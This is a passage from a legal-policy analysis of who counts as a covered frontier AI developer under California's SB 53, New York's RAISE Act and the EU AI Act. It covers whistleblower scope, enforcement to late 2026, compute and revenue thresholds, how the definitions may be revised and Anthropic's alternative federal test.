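The lab could argue that the law protects only its own staff, because it must post notices in workplaces it maintains and make sure new covered employees receive them, which it can hardly do in another company's office. But the ban on restrictive contracts has no such limit, and labs do sign confidentiality agreements with other companies' staff. Because SB 53 must be construed liberally, a court could reasonably protect the engineer against the lab while limiting the notice duty to the lab's own employees.

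An employee of the product company can rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code against her employer, because the section doesn't require the violation she reports to be the employer's. If she reports that the lab published a false transparency report, the product company can't punish her for doing so. SB 53 preserves this protection even for employees outside its definition of "covered employee".

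The definition excludes many people who work at the lab. An engineer who improves the model's coding skills doesn't qualify because they have no responsibility for critical incidents, and contractors generally don't qualify because they are not employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

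The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules. New York's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report a violation of law or a substantial danger to public safety, but only if the activity is their employer's. The product company's engineer would be protected if she reported dangers from its own sales of the model, but might not be if she reported only the lab's research.

### Enforcement by December 2026

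No state penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public in the law's first eleven months. California's main enforcement effort concerns OpenAI and the July attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) describes a broad inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and says the department is monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws, but it does not name SB 53.

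The lawsuit followed on 16 November. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that it also accuses OpenAI of deceptive statements about safety. In principle the state could bring such claims against any parent that took part in the conduct. SB 53's low maximum penalty may have made the older laws more attractive, but SB 53 would also be hard to apply to this attack, which caused no reported deaths, because most of SB 53's incident categories require death, injury or a catastrophe.

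In New York, a missing disclosure statement could be the first violation once the RAISE Act takes effect in January.

Since August, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Quartz, 2026). Its procedural rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have announced any fine under Article 101 by early December. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages.

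## The companies covered so far and how the definitions can change

SB 53 does not create a register of frontier developers, and New York's regulator has not yet published its list of companies that have filed. For now, the companies' own safety documents are the best public evidence of which ones expect the laws to apply to them. This evidence is imperfect because a company can publish a framework without being legally required to.

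### The frameworks and the names on them

Three companies published frameworks around the time of the state laws. Anthropic released a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025, separate from its older voluntary policy. xAI dated its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, and expressly designed it to align with the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq. Microsoft had already used the same title for its own document in February 2025.

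Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had frameworks before SB 53 passed because they had promised at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul to write them. California accepts an older framework if it covers the ten subjects on the state's list. A voluntary policy could easily have left some of these out, such as how the company decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

The brand on a framework's cover does not show which company is the frontier developer. Neither California nor New York requires the framework to give the developer's legal name, and California's basic transparency report need only give the developer's website, which a whole corporate group may share. Only New York's disclosure statement has to name the developer.

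This could matter for Google. Its Gemini models come from Google DeepMind, a unit formed in 2023 from Google's research team and DeepMind, a London lab that Google bought in 2014. Alphabet owns Google. If an American company and a British one both took part in a training run, each may be a person who trained the model. Alphabet's revenue makes either of them a large developer, so the upper tier applies in any case. But the state would still need to know which company to sue over a broken promise, and which company's discovery of an incident starts the reporting period.

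If a listed parent employs the researchers and runs the training itself, the parent is the frontier developer. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, after xAI had published its December framework, and xAI now operates as SpaceXAI. The new name does not change who trained the earlier models, so the framework's promises still bind that company or its legal successor, but they do not automatically bind other SpaceX companies.

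The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised the duty as writing, implementing, complying with and publishing a framework that applies to "the large frontier developer's frontier models". A group that buys a lab with its own frontier model therefore cannot assume that its existing framework covers the lab. The lab is a separate frontier developer and must adopt a framework itself. Neither law seems to prohibit it from adopting the parent's framework and posting it on its own website, but the parent's risk thresholds may not suit a model that the parent's staff did not build.

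A framework doesn't cover a product company elsewhere in the group unless the document includes it. It can do this in one sentence, by defining "we" as the developer and every company the developer controls or shares a controller with. If a framework uses "we" without defining it, the developer can later argue that the word referred only to itself.

### The names on the EU's lists

The European Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to its voluntary Code of Practice had about two dozen names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Most are trade names, so the list doesn't show which company in each corporate group is the provider. Many of the other signatories were small firms, and signing doesn't mean that a company has a model with systemic risk.

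Meta refused to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Neither decision affects whether the company is a provider, because the duties come from the EU AI Act itself.

Customer contracts name companies more exactly, but the company that signs the contract may not be the model's provider. OpenAI's terms for consumers in the European Economic Area name OpenAI Ireland Ltd, and Anthropic's also name an Irish subsidiary. The licence for Meta's Llama 4 models defines "Meta" as Meta Platforms Ireland Limited for users based in the area and as the American parent for everyone else. An Irish subsidiary that signs contracts has probably neither developed the model nor had it developed, so the American company is more likely to be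 the provider. The subsidiary would be a stronger candidate if it had commissioned the model, which is unusual when the parent employs the researchers.

The public summary of training content is the document most likely to name the provider. The Commission's template has fields for the names and contact details of the provider and its authorised representative, and for the name of the base model if the model is a modified version of another. Older models may not have a summary until August 2027. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The list will be most useful if it names companies as well as models.

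### How many models and developers are covered

Counts of models above the thresholds come mainly from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the compute used to train published models. When a developer doesn't disclose the figure, Epoch estimates it from the chips and the length of the training run, or from the size of the model and its training data. Epoch's database concentrates on notable models, meaning those that are influential, widely used or technically advanced, and Epoch can't include models that labs have kept secret.

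By Epoch's estimates, xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Maldonado cites Epoch's projection of roughly 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In July 2026 or later, Mondaq put the current number at a "handful" and gave the same projections. The projections were made in 2025 by extending past trends, so they are not counts of existing models.

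The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is ten times lower than California's and New York's, and more models have crossed it. Epoch had identified over 30 by June 2025. In a forecast published that spring, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning expected between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 (90% confidence intervals). They projected the total compute available for training and divided it among models of different sizes, so the result depends on spending continuing to rise and on labs splitting their compute between large and small models much as they do now.

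There are fewer developers than models, since a leading lab may release several such models in a year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. That is plausible as an order of magnitude, but hard to reconcile with the article's claim that no current model meets the threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Grok 3 had passed the threshold seven months before the governor signed the law.

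Microsoft is a doubtful entry on the list because its status depends on its own model training, not on its size or its sales of OpenAI's models. In August 2025 it announced MAI-1-preview, its first foundation model trained entirely in-house, and said the training had used about 15,000 H100 chips. At the speed the Commission assumes for that chip, they would have had to run continuously for more than five months to reach 10^26 FLOP. Microsoft may have become a frontier developer through a later model or a plan to train one.

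If the projections are roughly right, many of the new models will come from companies with less money than today's leaders, because the cost of a training run at this scale is falling. In 2025 almost every company that could pay for such a run also met the revenue test for a large developer. By 2030 a sizeable group of frontier developers may fall below that test and have only the basic duties.

### What California's Department of Technology can recommend

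SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions and report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. There was no sign of the first report in early December. The department invited comments until 1 June 2026 through a form with a field for each of three definitions, and has said it may publish all the responses with the senders' names.

The annual review must cover the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Just as many cases depend on other terms, including "affiliate", "deploy" and the undefined "third party". The review does not have to cover those, but the department could presumably comment on them.

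The law sets a goal for each of the three definitions, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page reproduces these goals. The definition of a frontier developer should apply to developers of frontier models "who are themselves at the frontier" of AI development. A bank that spends a few hours fine-tuning an open model is not at the frontier in any ordinary sense, so the phrase further supports counting only a modifier's own compute. But the phrase describes what future definitions should achieve, so a court might give it little weight when interpreting the present one.

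The upper tier is meant to apply to "well-resourced" frontier developers. Revenue is one sign of resources, but a lab that has raised $4 billion and has no revenue is also well resourced. The department could therefore recommend adding a spending or funding test without departing from its instructions.

The department must also consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it and whether outsiders can check this, and it must aim to keep the determination simple. If Congress or a federal agency adopts a definition, the department's recommendations must align with it as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. A federal statute could therefore influence California's definitions even if it left the state law in force.

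Only the Legislature can adopt a change, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. Earlier versions of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The September 2025 amendments replaced that power with the department's reports, one of several concessions to the bill's opponents. Changing the definition by legislation is slower. If the department recommends a new threshold in January 2027 and legislators pass it that September, the change will normally take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency statute can take effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

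Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the value of SB 53 will depend partly on whether California keeps updating its definition of the frontier. New York and Illinois copied the current definition, and that uniformity makes it practical for a developer to run one compliance programme for all three states. An update in California would end the uniformity unless its legislators persuaded the other two states to make the same change at about the same time.

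### What New York's regulator and the Commission can change

New York's office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules, without the legislature, that explain what counts as control, how to add up gross revenues, or when two companies act in concert. It normally has to publish a proposed rule and allow 60 days for comment. Its general power to implement the act does not naturally extend to changing the 10^26 threshold, and New York's courts have struck down regulations in which an agency made policy choices that belonged to the legislature.

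The Commission has more room to change the definitions. It wrote the guidelines on who is a provider and can revise their one-third threshold for modifications when it chooses, although the Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. The 10^25 threshold is in the Act itself, but Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend it by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, which they can extend by another three.

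A change to the threshold would also affect companies that modify models. When a modifier can't find out how much compute was used to train the base model, the guidelines set the cutoff at a third of the systemic-risk threshold. If the Commission raised that threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the cutoff would presumably rise from about 3.3×10^24 to 3.3×10^25 FLOP.

The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold as having systemic risk, without changing the rule for all models. It uses criteria in an annex to the Act, including the model's size, abilities and reach. The annex presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to a model. A company that distils a small but capable model could therefore face the heavier duties if enough businesses have access to it.

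| | Who can act without the legislature | What they can change | What they cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | Nobody; the Department of Technology only recommends | Nothing in the definitions | Compute line, revenue line, definition of a developer |
| **New York** | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | The meaning of undefined terms, by rule | Probably the compute and revenue lines |
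| **EU** | The Commission | The guidelines; the 10^25 line, unless the Parliament or the Council objects; the status of individual models | The definition of a provider |

### Raising, lowering or moving the compute line

There are good arguments for both raising and lowering the compute threshold. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred, many of which pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. That is a reason to raise it. She also expects better training methods to produce the same abilities with less compute, and notes that newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, which training compute doesn't measure. Those are reasons to lower the threshold or stop relying on it.

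In its *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025) to the experts advising California, the legal research institute LawAI argued that numerical thresholds help keep a policy narrow. But it accepted that fixed numbers are particularly likely to become obsolete and will need updating.

One alternative that would keep the law focused on the leading developers is a threshold that rises with the technology, such as a tenth of the compute used for the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimated that such a threshold would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, while a fixed threshold covers more each year.

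A threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run would also be hard to apply. Suppose a lab trains a model with 3×10^26 FLOP while the largest known run is 2×10^27. The threshold is 2×10^26, so the lab is covered. If a rival then trains a model with 5×10^27, the threshold rises to 5×10^26 and the lab is no longer covered, although its model is no less dangerous. A company planning a run could not know what the threshold would be when it finished, and outsiders could not check the threshold if the largest developer kept its compute secret. California's instructions to the department weigh against a rule that companies cannot predict or outsiders cannot check.

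Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. It would measure what the laws are meant to guard against. But a developer can test for those capabilities only after training a model, and some duties, such as New York's filing requirement, start earlier. A compute threshold could still serve as a first screen, with tests to exempt models that turn out to be harmless. The EU presumption already works roughly this way.

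### The Carnegie and AEI reports

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies such policies should cover among the design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safeguards and gives the state the means to check them. On that view, gaps in coverage reduce the evidence the law produces, because a well-funded lab below the revenue threshold sends the state no summaries of its internal use for legislators to learn from.

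The report's advisers included Dean Ball, who had proposed a more radical answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that statutes should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses. This approach would remove many of the questions about fine-tuning and split training runs, because nobody would have to count the compute in a given model. Questions about corporate groups would remain, since the law would still have to define where a company ends. California's expert group had disliked developer-level thresholds, chiefly because they miss small but influential labs.

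Two contributors to *Trust but Verify* joined leading AI developers after their work on the report. Ball is now at OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a member of the writing group, is at Anthropic.

In an October 2026 report for AEI, a more market-minded institution, John Bailey starts from a similar position. He considers mandatory transparency the right first step for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Publishing a short report costs little, so a broad lower tier is easier to justify. If states go on to require outside testing, being covered will cost more and a badly placed threshold will do more harm.

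California may be about to take that step. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recommendations that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies" and require independent testing at every stage of development. Read literally, "all AI companies" would remove both the compute and the revenue thresholds, but the phrase may only mean that companies should no longer write their own standards. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes one of the duties, demonstrating that a model can be shut down in an emergency, as applying to developers of "large AI systems".

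The same recommendations would cut California's deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

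Critics of the whole approach think the choice of developer matters less than these debates suggest. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, also published by AEI, argues that managing the risks in every industry that uses AI is as important as managing those of frontier models, and that the models' developers cannot do it alone. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but consider them wholly incomplete while the markets for data, cloud computing and search stay largely unregulated. They want Congress to create an expert agency. Neither article is a reply to the Carnegie or AEI report.

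Their argument has some merit for the invented corporate group, where the product company sells the model and has no duties under either state law. Rules for the industries that use AI could apply to the product company directly. Those rules could not replace the developer's duties, because a hospital or bank that buys the model cannot test whether it would help someone make biological weapons, and cannot access the versions the lab uses only internally.

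### Anthropic's alternative test

Anthropic has proposed a different threshold for federal law. Its June 2026 framework, which it has since turned into a draft bill, would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The framework brings back the spending test from the company's 2025 proposal and counts a narrower range of revenue.

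The table compares it with the state test. Every company listed has trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. The last column is based on the assumption that affiliates' AI revenue and research spending count.

| Developer | California and New York | Anthropic's 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| **A lab with $15 million in revenue that spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research** | Basic duties | Covered |
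| **A lab with $20 million in AI revenue and $150 million in research spending, whose owner also controls a $900 million shipping company** | Large | Not covered |
| **A bank with $30 billion in revenue, no AI sales and an AI budget of $200 million** | Large | Not covered |
| **A lab with $600 million in AI revenue** | Large | Covered |

The proposal handles the first two cases better than the state laws do, since a shipping company's revenue reveals little about a lab. The bank is a harder case, because it would not be covered even though it has trained a model powerful enough to worry a regulator and can easily afford to write a safety framework. Its status would also depend on what "from AI" means. If the model approves loans, the bank could say that it earns interest and sells no AI, and a search company could say the same about advertisements shown beside AI-written answers.

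Unlike the state laws, Anthropic's framework would put no duties on a developer below its thresholds, and the draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If the override covered the basic duties, the bank and the lab with the shipping affiliate would go from having the full set of state duties to having none. The bill is an early draft, and Congress has several competing proposals before it.
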